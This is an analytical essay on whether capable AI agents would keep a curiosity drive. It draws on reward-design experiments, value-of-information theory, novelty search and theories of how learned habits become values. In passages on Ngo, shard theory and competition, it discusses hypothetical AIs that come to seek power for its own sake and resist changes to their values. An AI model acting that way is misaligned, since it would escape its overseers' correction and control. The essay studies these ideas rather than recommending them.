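The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one acting at random, averaging fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. Singh and colleagues, who describe a similar experiment, say the bird gets stuck because its model wrongly predicts food in places where it has found food before. Unlimited planning made things worse here because the bird's model of the world was wrong.

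Adding the reward for neglected actions raised the total to about 12 times what random action achieved. The bird's model was as bad as before, but the bird no longer stayed where the model predicted food. The best mixture gave a weight of 0.989 to neglected actions and only 0.147 to eating, yet the bird ate thousands of times as many worms as one rewarded only for eating.

The last agent in the table had no reward for exploring. It kept track of which corridor ends it had visited since its last meal, and its planning accounted for how its beliefs would change as it looked. It ate about 55 per cent more than the curious bird, so explicit calculation beat the drive that had rescued the weaker agent. The drive sends the bird to places it has not visited lately, which is a rough guide to where the worm may be, while the calculating agent works out where the worm can still be. But the calculating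 agent needed a better kind of model and a harder form of planning, and the comparison does not adjust for either.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that limited agents do not always need more curiosity. The grid had a two-square dark room in the middle, where the bird could not tell the squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, the bird repeatedly entered the room and left on the same side, because it expected to come out on the other side some of the time. The best reward included a small bonus for actions the bird had seldom tried and a large penalty for being where its predictions were poor. With this reward, the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step, close to the optimum of 0.0903, compared with 0.0138 when rewarded only for eating. The penalty is the reverse of Schmidhuber's 1990 curiosity scheme, which rewarded a program for making prediction errors.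 Seeking errors is useful when an agent can learn from them, but the bird could not learn from its errors in the dark room.

### As the limits are lifted

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that specially chosen rewards stop helping once an agent has no limits. An unlimited agent that pursues the designer's objective already does as well as possible, so no other reward can improve on it. The paper states the conjecture for E, the best limited agent, and F, the best unlimited one. But the reasoning fits C and F, which are both unlimited and differ only in their reward. Sorg's thesis compares those two. In either version, a curiosity drive has less room to help as agents become less limited.

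This agrees with the argument that a superintelligence would not need curiosity, but whether an agent counts as "unlimited" depends on the task. Planning 8 steps ahead is enough on a grid of nine squares but not on a much larger one. An agent that becomes more capable may also take on harder problems, and so remain about as limited relative to its task as before.

The first experiment also did not count the computation needed to find a good reward, which Sorg and colleagues found for the bird by running many simulations. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) counted it in *Strong Mitigation*. Their agent divides its computing time between two parts. One plans and acts, while the other adjusts the reward that the first pursues and judges the results by the designer's objective. On a grid of 15 squares, this agent did better than an ordinary planner when each had less than about 0.22 milliseconds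 per decision. With more time, the ordinary planner did better, and it acted optimally once it could look 11 steps ahead.

On a larger grid with pits, and with a different planning method, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds for agents that started with a correct model of the grid. When the agents had to learn the model, the one that adjusted its own reward won at every setting tested, partly because it explored persistently and so learned the model faster.

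More computing time was therefore a good substitute for curiosity only when the agent already knew how its world worked. But the ordinary planners in these tests treated their current model as if it were true and explored only through occasional random actions. They never estimated what they might gain by improving the model. More computing time does not make such an agent calculate the value of information, so its failure is not evidence against that approach.

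### What calculation costs

Estimating the value of one simple observation is often easy. Choosing among combinations of observations is harder, because two tests that are useless separately can settle a question when used together. With 20 yes-or-no tests, there are about a million possible patterns of results to average over, and with 50 there are about a million billion.

Cleverer methods avoid this growth in some cases. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give efficient and exact methods for chains, in which each unknown quantity depends directly only on its neighbours. The temperature at one sensor over a day is an example, but they call scheduling several related sensors "wildly intractable". They also prove that such methods are unlikely to exist for many other problems. Even when a single hidden cause produces several separate signs,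 as a disease produces symptoms, computing the value of a set of observations is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logical puzzle. Choosing the best set is harder still for networks of causes that contain no loops, although other calculations on such networks are easy.

These results are about exact answers in the worst case. An agent can approximate instead, usually by picking the most useful observation first, then the next most useful, and so on. Krause and Guestrin note that this method is not guaranteed to do well in general. Guarantees do exist for information gain, which measures how much uncertainty an observation removes, regardless of what the knowledge is good for. Under certain assumptions, an efficient method can achieve at least 63 per cent of the greatest possible gain. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*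 (2012) proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Information gain is a standard curiosity reward, but computing it exactly can be as hard as computing the value of information, so a curiosity drive does not always avoid the difficulty. The reward for neglected actions takes little computation because it needs only a record of when the bird last did each action, not an estimate of what the information is worth.

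Sorg found a bonus that keeps more of the calculation. It suits an agent that can update its beliefs correctly but lacks the resources to plan for everything it might learn. The bonus rewards the agent in proportion to how uncertain it still is about the results of its actions. Sorg proved that an agent with this bonus explores efficiently.

An agent also has to decide whether a calculation is worth doing. In work published in 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated thinking as a kind of action. The value of a computation is the improvement it is expected to make to the agent's decision, minus the value of the time and resources it uses. Estimating that value also takes thought. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how an agent should divide its effort between solving a problem and deciding how to solve it. The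 agent could also ask whether the estimate itself is worth making, and so on, but at some point it has to act on a rule without first evaluating it.

The two-lever example shows how small the benefit of calculating can be. Trying the new lever loses 0.12 on average if only one pull is left and gains if at least three are left. Suppose an agent meets many such tasks, and one in ten has a single pull left while the rest have at least three. A curiosity bonus of 0.3 makes the agent try the new lever every time, which is right in nine tasks out of ten. An agent that calculates also avoids the loss in the tenth, which gains it an average of 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.012 per task. If calculating reduces its reward by more than 0.012 per task, the agent does better to rely on the bonus.

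An agent with neither the calculation nor the bonus does much worse. If the longer tasks have ten pulls each, an agent that calculates gets 0.621 more per task than one that never tries the new lever, before any deduction for the calculation. The agent with the bonus gets 0.609 more, or 98 per cent of that benefit, without calculating.

This result depends on how often the agent meets a case that the bonus handles badly. With ten unpromising new levers and 20 pulls left, the same bonus lost about 2.4. If one task in a hundred is like that, calculating is worth about 0.036 per task, three times as much as before. The agent also has options between calculating every time and never calculating. In the original mixture of tasks, a rule against trying new levers on the last pull would gain the full 0.012 with a single check.

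### Payoffs that nobody can foresee

Some discoveries matter only because of what they later lead to, and limited computing power is only part of the reason they are hard to value. Lehman and Stanley (2011) studied this problem in *Abandoning Objectives*, which concerns evolutionary computation, where a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the ones that score best, and varies them to make the next generation. The score normally measures progress towards a goal, so it can lead the search into a dead end when the first steps towards the goal look like steps backwards. Their example is a woven finger trap, which tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens only when they push them together.

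Suppose ten designs stand in a row and score 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 4, 8 and 10. A search that starts with the first and moves only to a better neighbour will stop at the third, which scores 5. A search that always moves to an untried neighbour will continue through the next five, which all score lower, and reach the design that scores 10.

Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, ignores the score and keeps whatever behaves differently from what came before. They tried it on simulated robots finding their way through a maze with misleading dead ends, and on two-legged robots learning to walk. Novelty search found successful maze robots after significantly fewer trials than a search guided by progress towards the exit, and its walkers went significantly further. It does not have to try every possible design, because many designs behave the same way. *Novelty Search and the Problem with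 Objectives* adds that the score gives less guidance the more ambitious the goal is.

Lehman and Stanley compare novelty search with a search that follows its score, not with an agent that estimates the value of information, and they do not consider novelty search a cure for every problem. In the row of ten designs, suppose that an agent has reached the third and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of finding a 10 within the next seven. The expected gain from looking is 0.2 × 5 = 1. If each test subtracts 0.1 from that gain, seven tests subtract 0.7, so an agent with no taste for novelty should still continue, although it expects the next few designs to be worse.

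The agent needs a basis for its 20 per cent estimate. In a familiar kind of problem, it can look at how often past detours led to something better, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable agent to handle information whose use is not obvious. In a new kind of problem, it may have no such record. Lehman and Stanley point out that the intermediate steps to an ambitious goal may be impossible to identify in advance. An agent with no basis for an estimate still has to decide how much to explore, and a general preference for novelty is one way to decide.

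### Which curiosity for which world

Curiosity drives also have to suit the agent's surroundings. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) compared six drives in simulated worlds made of rooms and corridors. Novelty leads an agent to places it has seldom visited, surprise leads it to outcomes it thought unlikely, and information gain leads it to experiences that change its model a lot. The other three drives reward an agent for having many options with predictable results, for varied behaviour combined with surprise, and for reaching places that are rare or hard to get to.

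They judged each agent in three ways: how much of the world it discovered, how accurate its model became, and how evenly it spread its visits. Even visits matter in a changing world, because food or danger may appear later in a place the agent has stopped checking. Most of the worlds had 100 locations, and the agents explored for 2,000 steps. In a plain world, novelty, surprise and information gain were about equally good at discovering new places. Certain features of a world separated them:

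| Feature of the world | Drive that did well | Drive that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| A room that is easy to enter and hard to leave | Novelty, at discovering new places | Surprise and information gain, because testing every action kept taking the agent back to the room |
| A room with many one-way exits | Surprise and information gain, at building an accurate model | Novelty, because the agent avoided going back to the room to try the other exits |
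| A room where actions have partly random results | Novelty, at spreading visits evenly | Surprise, because the agent tended to stay where results remained unpredictable |

Novelty was among the best drives when most of the world was a single long corridor, but among the worst at discovery and model-building when the corridor branched like a tree. The drive to have many predictable options did badly in every world, because unexplored places did not seem to offer any.

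A fixed drive can still be fairly robust to changes in the agent's world if it combines two kinds of curiosity. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best performance on all three measures across 135 further kinds of world, and it was also very good at collecting external rewards. The study compared curious agents only with one another and with random behaviour. None of the agents calculated how useful information would be for some further goal, so the results help in choosing a drive but don't show whether an agent that makes this calculation would need one.

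### Becoming capable in the first place

Schmidhuber (2006), in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, also allows that a "universal" learner, one that is optimal across a huge range of environments, could find out whether curiosity is useful. But he instead assumes that learning about the world is worthwhile and builds in a curiosity reward. The ideal predictor he describes in the same paper cannot be computed, and a practical learner would have to explore before it could find out whether exploring was useful.

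The reader who objected under Soares's post had this early stage in mind. This reader thinks a curiosity drive helps a mind become capable by adding to the rewards a learner receives and letting it improve its abilities through free play. The reader therefore expects powerful AIs to have such drives unless their makers go to a lot of trouble to leave them out.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how play can prepare a learner for a task it has not yet faced. A program lives for 20,000 steps on a grid with two boxes. For the first half of its life the boxes are empty. After that, every closed box contains food, which escapes unless the program eats it immediately after opening the box. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. In the first half of its life the program learned where the boxes were, how to open them and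 how to move between them, so it was ready when the food appeared. It ate more than a program with the best reward function based on food alone, which tended to stay by one box and wait for it to close. Under some other reward functions, the program kept both boxes open even more of the time but failed to eat.

The experiment supports the reader's point about learning, but the drive came from a search over many complete lives in which boxes eventually contained food. The program did not need information about the boxes' later value, because the search had already taken it into account. Evolution does something similar when animals live in much the same way for many generations. The makers of an AI may have other ways of giving it a start, such as records of what people have already learned. They may also be able to switch off a drive after it has helped the AI during training.

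### A useful shortcut need not be an end

These findings give limited agents a good reason to explore more than they would by following their own estimates. They don't establish that such agents must value discovery for its own sake, since an agent could make a habit of looking into whatever it has neglected and keep that habit only because it has been useful.

Each bird in the experiments by Sorg and colleagues planned to maximize its reward, which included a bonus for doing what it had not done lately. The designer included this bonus to help the bird find worms, but the bird received it whether or not it found any, so it would have kept exploring even if the worms had disappeared for good.

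Bratman and colleagues built a two-part agent for which exploring is closer to a habit. The first part acts, pursuing whatever reward the second part gives it, which can include a reward for exploring. The second part evaluates rewards only by the designer's objective and changes them if a different mixture brings in more food. The agent as a whole therefore uses curiosity as a tool, and it doesn't have to calculate the value of information to do this because it can try different rewards and compare the results. When computing time was short, it still did better than the ordinary planner, so a limited agent can benefit from a curiosity reward without permanently committing to it.

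But an agent that started with the best reward did better still, because it spent none of its life finding that reward. This favours a built-in drive, whether designed or evolved, when the agent's environment is predictable. The agent has more to gain from curiosity it can revise when the environment is unpredictable.

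## The case that learned heuristics turn into values

An agent that explores only because exploring has worked may later come to value discovery for its own sake. Philosophers and psychologists described this kind of change in people long ago, and several AI researchers expect something similar in trained systems. They disagree about what causes the change, and so about whether curiosity is one of the habits an agent would come to value.

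### From means to end in people

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that people ultimately desire only happiness, so he had to explain why some of them want money or virtue for its own sake. In his account, people at first want money only for what it will buy. But they associate having money so strongly with getting what they want that having it becomes a pleasure in itself. The desire to own money is often stronger than the desire to spend it, and can keep growing as the desire for things to buy fades. Money has then become "part of the end", and Mill thought the same could happen with power, fame and virtue.

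G. E. Moore objected in the *Hedonism* chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903) that if people want money in itself, then pleasure is not the only thing they desire. This is a problem for Mill's theory of happiness, but not for his observation about misers, who go on hoarding money they will never spend whether or not one counts the hoard as part of their happiness.

Mill distinguished this change from forming a habit. People start doing something because they desire it, but they may continue from habit after the desire has gone, sometimes even when they would, on reflection, prefer to stop. Someone who reads about a new subject every evening may have come to love learning for its own sake or may just have a routine, and the two look alike from outside.

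In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may still long for the sea after he has become a wealthy banker. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his standards lose him money. A student who takes a course only because it is compulsory may become absorbed in the subject for life. Allport mentioned curiosity as one of several supposed instincts. He argued that if people in fact acquire these, they must be self-sustaining motives of the same kind.

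The psychologist William McDougall had already objected that if habits turn into motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives, yet people seldom walk or get dressed just because they are good at it. Allport largely accepted this and amended the theory to say that a skill drives people only while they are still mastering it, so a small child walks for the sake of walking but an adult walks to get somewhere. On the amended theory, an interest lasts only if its goal can never be fully reached, and Allport's examples include art, science and the wish to acquire learning.

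By this test, curiosity is a much better candidate for an end in itself than opening car doors, because answering one question usually raises others. But the test also suggests that an agent that had learned nearly everything it could use might lose its acquired interest in finding out more.

Allport's experimental evidence shows that habits can outlast their use, but not that the animals value them. Rats that had learned a habit when hungry often performed it when full. Other rats kept taking a long, difficult path for a while after learning a short, easy one. A researcher irritated rats' ears with a sticky solution, and a month later the rats were still cleaning them very often, although a microscope showed no trace of irritation. All these rats may just have been slow to unlearn a response. Allport's examples of the sailor and the workman come closer to supporting the theory, but they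 are everyday observations, and he did not rule out that a present satisfaction, such as pride, keeps the old motive going.

### Finding the purpose of a habit

Mill explains the change by association, and Allport says little about how it happens. Ruthenis, in *Value Formation*, describes step by step how an agent could turn its habits into goals. This account applies to any agent shaped by a process that makes small changes and keeps the ones that help immediately. Evolution is roughly such a process, and so is gradient descent, which trains a neural network by repeatedly and slightly adjusting its internal numbers.

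The agent starts with heuristics, each of which favours certain actions in response to some part of the world. An early form of curiosity might be a tendency to approach unfamiliar objects and handle them until they stop doing anything unexpected. The agent does not know that this helps it find food. It has the tendency only because the process that shaped the agent kept it. Ruthenis assumes that the heuristics together work much better than random behaviour.

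Fixed responses eventually aren't enough in a complicated world, so the process adds a general-purpose search. The search takes the agent's model of the world and a target, and returns the actions that should bring the agent closest to the target. This lets the agent plan how to open a kind of box it has never seen before, provided something supplies the target.

Ruthenis gives two main reasons why the agent would not get the obvious target, which is whatever the process selects for, such as reproduction or a training reward. First, the agent's model of the world may not contain that target, just as Stone Age people had no concept of genes. Second, even if it does, an agent that planned only for that target would stop using its heuristics, which hold knowledge it has nowhere else. The curious agent behaves as though unfamiliar objects were worth examining, but its model of the world does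 not include that fact. If it suddenly planned only for food, it would ignore such objects and might eat less than before. A process that keeps only immediate improvements would not make this change.

So the heuristics supply the search's targets at first. When the agent hears an odd noise, they might set the search to finding the cause. They might also make it hard for the agent to think about anything else, or make it turn its head before it has planned anything. Ruthenis sees all three kinds of influence in human emotions and instincts.

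The agent can plan better if it understands what its heuristics do, so the process favours a search that studies them. The search records when each heuristic takes effect and what usually follows, and tests how it responds to imagined situations. Suppose that in 100 investigations the agent came to understand the object 90 times and found food five times, and that this heuristic responds to an imagined puzzle with no possible use but not to an imagined bowl of familiar food. The agent will conclude that the heuristic is for understanding things. That is wrong about why the heuristic exists, which is because of the food, but it is the best description of how the heuristic works. Ruthenis makes the same point about chess, where a good method of playing refers only to the game, whatever the player's reason for wanting to win.

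An agent can discover what a habit seems to be for without gaining a new goal, just as a person can work out that blushing signals embarrassment without wanting to blush. Ruthenis answers that the search needs some target right away, and that the apparent purposes of all the heuristics together are the best one available. The agent already does fairly well by following its heuristics, and it should do better by pursuing their apparent purposes, because it can then find new ways to achieve them. The process therefore favours a search that adopts these purposes as goals. If the model is right, the agent would come to want understanding in this way.

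The argument may count too many heuristics as values. People also have a heuristic for folding blankets, and it seems to be only a skill. Ruthenis considers this objection and decides that even blanket-folding is a candidate value, but one too weak to have much influence on the agent's final goals. Heuristics that affect how the agent thinks are more likely to shape its final goals than those that only affect its movements, because they can interfere with how it settles those goals. Curiosity affects what an agent pays attention to and which questions it asks, so it should have far more influence than blanket-folding.

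The essayist tsvibt describes a similar self-interpretation in *Ah Motiva 2*. People who conclude that God gave them a voice so that they could sing read a purpose into something they already had, and gain a new aim. A mind could treat each of its parts as a weak version of something in a stronger mind, and adopt the aims that the stronger mind would have. An agent that interpreted its curiosity this way might decide that it was meant to understand the world. But it might equally decide that it was meant to survive and that curiosity was one means of surviving, because the same evidence fits both readings.

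### Merging and simplifying

An agent that has turned many heuristics into goals will find that some of them conflict and that weighing them all before every decision takes time. Ruthenis expects it to combine them. If two goals both help maintain some third condition, the agent may adopt that condition as its goal and stop caring about the original two. For example, a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows may conclude that he really valued status, and happily exchange them for yachts and champagne. Unrelated goals stay separate, and a goal that always conflicts with a stronger one may disappear.

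This could strengthen curiosity or eliminate it. An agent that likes investigating noises, taking things apart and asking questions might conclude that it wants to understand the world. Or it might notice that all three activities help it control its surroundings, adopt control as its goal, and then investigate only when doing so gives it more control.

The outcome can also depend on the order of the agent's experiences. Ruthenis imagines a person who lives where spiders are rare and comes to like them through enjoying pictures of them and reading about them. This person then moves to a country full of spiders, discovers a strong fear of being near one, and may settle for liking them from a distance. Someone who had felt the fear from the start might have developed a much weaker interest.

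The AI researcher Richard Ngo discusses the same kind of merging in *Value systematization*. He contrasts terminal values with strategies, which an agent typically discards when they are no longer useful, though he doesn't think every motive fits clearly into one group. An agent systematizes its values when it comes to see them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare.

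This makes an agent's values simpler and gives it clear answers where its old values were vague or in conflict. But the agent may have to give up things it cared about. Ngo calls the preference for keeping existing values conservatism. He thinks utilitarianism appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism, because it requires accepting many counterintuitive conclusions.

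Ngo says an AI might learn to value curiosity, among other things, because its users approve of curiosity in some contexts. He suggests that an AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematize them into "gaining power over the world". Curiosity would then be a strategy again, and the AI would investigate only what it expected to help it gain power. Ngo describes a similar change in a person who values honesty for its own sake. The person becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its consequences, and begins to lie whenever lying is useful.

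But the AI might instead come to see tools and resources as means of finding things out, and curiosity would then be the broader value that absorbed the others. Predicting which would happen requires knowing how simple each value is in the AI's own terms and how strongly the AI prefers to keep the values it has. Nobody can yet measure either, and Ngo agrees that the whole idea is very speculative.

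The AI might also not merge its curiosity with anything. Ngo notes that people feel a strong urge to systematize their morals but hardly any to systematize their tastes in food, and curiosity may be more like a taste. He expects early general-purpose AIs to be more conservative than people, because the human brain is much more limited in its size and in the data it can learn from, and so needs simplicity more.

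A commenter under Ngo's post, evidently Ruthenis, had earlier proposed a nearly identical model but now prefers a simpler explanation. If an agent wants three things for their own sake, it has no obvious reason to replace them with a fourth. It could use the fourth as a shortcut for quick planning and check occasionally that the shortcut still served the original three. An ideal agent would never confuse the shortcut with its real goals, but people do, so they drift towards whatever broad aims they use most often in planning. Ngo replied that this drift is probably part of the explanation in people, but thought it more important that broader values are better defined.

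This kind of confusion could turn curiosity into a value without any self-interpretation. "Find out more" is a useful shortcut for almost any goal, so an agent would use it constantly while the goals it served kept changing. If the agent remembered the shortcut but forgot the reasons for it, it might keep seeking information when it no longer had a use for it. Yudkowsky suggests that people probably don't store the history of their values, which would leave them open to this mistake. An agent with a reliable record of its reasons would be much less likely to make it.

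### Motives built by reinforcement

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory explains how learned heuristics could become values without the agent interpreting itself or forgetting anything. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by CHAI, the research centre where Turner was then working, describes human values as influences on decisions, built up by past rewards and activated in particular contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. Similar thoughts then become more likely in similar situations. Pope and Turner call the resulting influence a shard.

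Curiosity could develop in the same way. When a child looks into a cupboard and finds something delightful, the reward makes the child more likely to think of looking inside next time. After many such experiences, seeing a closed cupboard or an unopened parcel is enough to make the child want to look. This can happen whether or not the child knows why looking into things is useful.

Turner applies the theory to an imagined AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. The AI receives a reward whenever it gets near a diamond, and it has to complete harder and harder tasks to do so, including mazes and games of chess. It acquires a strong motive to get diamonds and weaker ones to play games and win human approval. It also acquires a motive to gain power, because power helped with many of its tasks. The AI could work out each time that power would lead to diamonds, but it no longer needs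 to, because training has built the motive into its weights, the internal numbers that gradient descent adjusts. If investigating things also helps with a wide range of tasks, training should build a motive to investigate, even if nobody rewards the AI for acquiring information.

In Ruthenis's model, heuristics become values partly because they existed before the agent could reason about its goals. The AI Turner describes understands the world in detail before it receives its first reward, yet it still comes to value a useful means as an end. On Turner's account, an agent could know why exploring is useful and still come to want it for its own sake.

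Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, later argued that repeatedly rewarding an AI for actions that gain power creates a "decent chance" that it will seek power for its own sake. Gwern Branwen objected that this seems no different from seeking power because it is useful. The two motives lead to the same behaviour as long as what the agent seeks remains useful. The behaviour differs on the last pull in the earlier example with two levers, where only an agent with a strong enough curiosity drive will try the new one. The agent must know that the pull is its last, since otherwise it might try the new lever because it misjudged how useful the information would be.

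Another reader suspected that Turner was describing a mind full of little agents with desires. That reader reports that Turner replied, in the discussion of *Intrinsic power seeking*, that the separate circuits are not agents and that the desire belongs to the system as a whole. By the same reasoning, an AI could want to discover things even if no single part of it was a desire for discovery.

Shard theory also offers a reason such a motive might last. Once Turner's AI can think about its own training, it resists changes that would make it care less about diamonds, much as the cube maximizer declined to pursue happiness. An AI that wanted to discover things would likewise resist any plan to remove its curiosity. Turner writes elsewhere that an agent's values influence which plans it considers at all, so this AI might never seriously consider such a plan.

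A weak motive has less protection, because Turner's AI eventually settles its competing motives into one consistent set of preferences, in which the strongest count most. *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* argues that Turner's account of reflection shows only that the AI will be able to tell what motives it has, and does not establish which of them will prevail. If that is right, the theory can explain how an AI would acquire a curiosity drive but cannot predict whether the drive would survive reflection.

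### Learned habits and innate drives

The *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* presents human values as rules of thumb that people need because they cannot calculate the best action every time. A commenter, apparently Steven Byrnes, replied that relying on a habit does not make it a value. In the commenter's view, anything people work out for themselves remains a means to an end even after it becomes a habit, unlike what evolution worked out for them, which they value for its own sake.

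This is why the commenter expects innate drives to last and learned habits to be fragile. As a child, the commenter learned to ask a parent for lifts, and stopped almost as soon as this was no longer a good way to get around. People walk the same way for decades without thinking about it, but change their gait as soon as they put on high heels. Dropping such habits takes no great intelligence. On this view, curiosity would last if it were an innate drive, but an agent that had merely learned to explore would stop once exploring was no longer useful.

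In these examples, people know what the habit is for and can tell quickly whether it is working, as someone in high heels can at the first step. Curiosity is harder to judge, because most investigations lead nowhere and a useful one may not prove useful for years. Suppose that looking into oddities has been useful once in every 100 cases, and then the world changes so that it never is again. The agent would need about 300 failures in a row before it could reject the old rate at the usual 5 per cent level, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. If it could trace only one benefit in ten back to the investigation that produced it, it would need about 3,000.

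An agent that cannot see why a habit works will be slow to drop it, even if the habit is only a means. This alone does not turn the habit into a value. An agent that had come to value discovery would want to keep investigating oddities even if somebody it trusted said that doing so had become useless, whereas an agent with only the habit would then have no reason to continue.

Allport describes people who keep a motive even when they know where it came from and that it no longer helps them. The writer W. E. Leonard traced an intense phobia back to a fright that a locomotive had given him early in life, but the phobia remained. The workman knows that his high standards are losing him money. These cases differ from the commenter's in a way that has little to do with how well people understand their habits:

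| Learned habit or motive | What the person knows | What happens when it stops being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a parent for a lift | It is a way of getting somewhere | The person soon stops |
| A way of walking | It does not work in high heels | The person changes it at once |
| High standards of workmanship | They now lose money | The person keeps them |
| Leonard's phobia | It began with a fright long ago | The fear remains |

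People find it much harder to give up a feeling or a standard than a method of getting what they want. The commenter could reply that the lasting motives draw on innate ones. Leonard learned to fear a particular thing, but evolution gave him the capacity for fear. The workman's standards may depend on an inborn wish for approval, and a student's lifelong interest in a subject may depend on inborn curiosity. It is hard to tell from human examples whether a learned interest could last without such support, because people have so many innate drives that could provide it.

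It is also unclear what would count as innate in an AI. If training is like evolution, every tendency a network has when training ends is innate, and by the commenter's reasoning a tendency to explore should be robust. If training is like an individual's lifetime, the same tendency is a learned habit and should be fragile. In Ruthenis's model, evolution, gradient descent and the brain's reward system are the same kind of process, so the model does not separate innate drives from learned ones.

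A network whose weights are fixed after training could decide not to act on its tendency to explore, but it could not unlearn the tendency just by thinking about it. Ruthenis also thinks fixed weights would make an AI's acquired goals less permanent than a person's. When a person adopts a broader goal, they form new habits around it and may lose the old ones, so the change is hard to undo. An AI with fixed weights would still have its original heuristics, so if it had concluded that they were all for gaining power, it could re-examine them and reach a different conclusion.

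### When a heuristic becomes a value

A heuristic is more likely to become a terminal value if it shapes an agent's goals as well as its actions. Someone who learns to fold blankets gains a skill but still wants the same things as before. Curiosity gives an agent new goals, such as finding out what made a noise, and the agent then plans how to achieve them. This seems to be the most important condition, because without it the agent has at most a habit that it is slow to drop.

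Whether a heuristic turns into a value also depends on whether the agent can trace its benefits. The benefits of curiosity tend to be rare, delayed or spread over many goals, so understanding is a more obvious purpose for an investigation than the food or safety that may eventually follow. But an agent that kept good records, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable agent to do, could treat curiosity as a policy with a known average return.

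Timing has a similar effect. If an agent has the heuristic before it can reason about its own goals, it may later notice that it is drawn to novelty and have to guess what purpose this serves. An agent that first learned to calculate the value of information, and then formed a habit of exploring to save effort, would already know the purpose. Turner's argument makes this order matter less, because training can keep strengthening a motive even in an agent that understands why the motive is useful.

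Finally, the agent must prefer to keep its values roughly as they are. An agent that cares much more about simplicity may absorb its curiosity into a broader goal, as in Ngo's example. In Ruthenis's model, an agent may also have heuristics that block certain changes to its values, and these can protect a value that would otherwise disappear. Whether an agent that reasons well would prefer to keep its values is a question for the theory of self-modification. This preference can only protect values the agent already has, so if the agent still regards exploration as a mere strategy when it begins to guard its values, it has no reason to guard exploration.

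## The case that curiosity survives through competition or design

Curiosity could also last for reasons outside the agent. If curious agents do better than their rivals, competition will make curiosity more common, and if people want curious AIs, they may build it in.

### What competition might preserve

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the essayist Scott Alexander worried that fierce competition between AIs would wipe out everything they valued except power, resources and making copies of themselves. An AI that pursued other aims would fall behind. In the December 2025 keynote, Millidge, an AI researcher, replied that human values came from this kind of competition. Affection helps animals cooperate, and anger leads them to punish cheats. Play and curiosity are simple exploration drives, which push a creature that learns from rewards to try unfamiliar things. Many other mammals have versions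 of these drives, and Millidge thinks a society of competing AIs might evolve something similar.

Competition doesn't have to make competitors alike. Plankton compete intensely in much the same water and are still enormously diverse. Millidge attributes this partly to frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy does worse as it becomes more common. Exploration could easily work this way. Suppose an explorer spends 2 to find something worth 5, while a copier spends nothing and gets 6 times the fraction of the population that explores. When half the population explores, both kinds gain 3. Whichever strategy falls below half gains more than the other and spreads, so neither eliminates the other.

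According to Millidge, cooperative values evolve when agents have roughly equal power, can gain by trading, remember one another and communicate well, and when there is some risk of cheating. Curiosity needs few of these conditions, since it can help an animal that lives alone. Limited computation matters most for curiosity. Millidge, who treats values as rules of thumb, says that AIs with enough computing power might just calculate endlessly and have no values in the usual sense. So curiosity might survive where power is too unequal for cooperative values to evolve, but by Millidge's account it could disappear once agents had enough computing power to calculate instead.

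One reader of the talk thought evolution could have given people quite different drives that worked as well, as different from the actual ones as a crab's leg is from a mouse's. Another thought AIs would not need a recognisable version of each human drive to spread through the environments they are likely to face. If they are right, competing AIs might have a drive to explore that people would hardly recognise as curiosity.

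### The claim that means become ends

The philosopher Nick Land makes the much stronger claim that capable agents converge on the pursuit of more intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and it treats the drives to gain knowledge, resources and ability as only tools. Pollack explains in *Of Machines and Monkeys* that if gathering resources became an end in itself, a supporter of orthogonality would see a reversal of means and ends, and resist it. Land denies that these drives need to serve any higher end, and thinks the distinction between means and ends eventually breaks down.

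The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* defends this view with an argument about competition. It grants that an AI could want only paperclips, and that an agent can behave curiously without valuing curiosity for its own sake. But it argues that such a narrow goal creates extra work. The agent must work out again what counts as a paperclip whenever its picture of the world changes, keep wanting paperclips after discovering that this goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptable. It must also compete with agents that pursue intelligence directly and don't have this extra work. The essay concludes that those agents should tend to win, so the pursuit of intelligence, which began as a means to other goals, becomes a goal in itself.

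The essay finds some support in human history, where an urge to explore the next valley grew into a project to map the oldest light in the universe. This is a good example of a drive broadening as intelligence increases. But people had the urge to begin with, so the example doesn't show that an agent without a curiosity drive would acquire one.

The argument also depends on the size of the extra burden, which the essay doesn't estimate. Keeping track of what counts as a paperclip might take a tiny fraction of a powerful AI's resources. An agent that wants knowledge may have an advantage in designing successors, because it can hand over to any successor that will go on learning, while the paperclip maker must check that each successor still wants paperclips. But an agent that wants knowledge also uses resources to learn facts it cannot use. If competition is fierce enough for the paperclip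 maker's small overhead to put it at a disadvantage, learning useless facts should be a disadvantage too.

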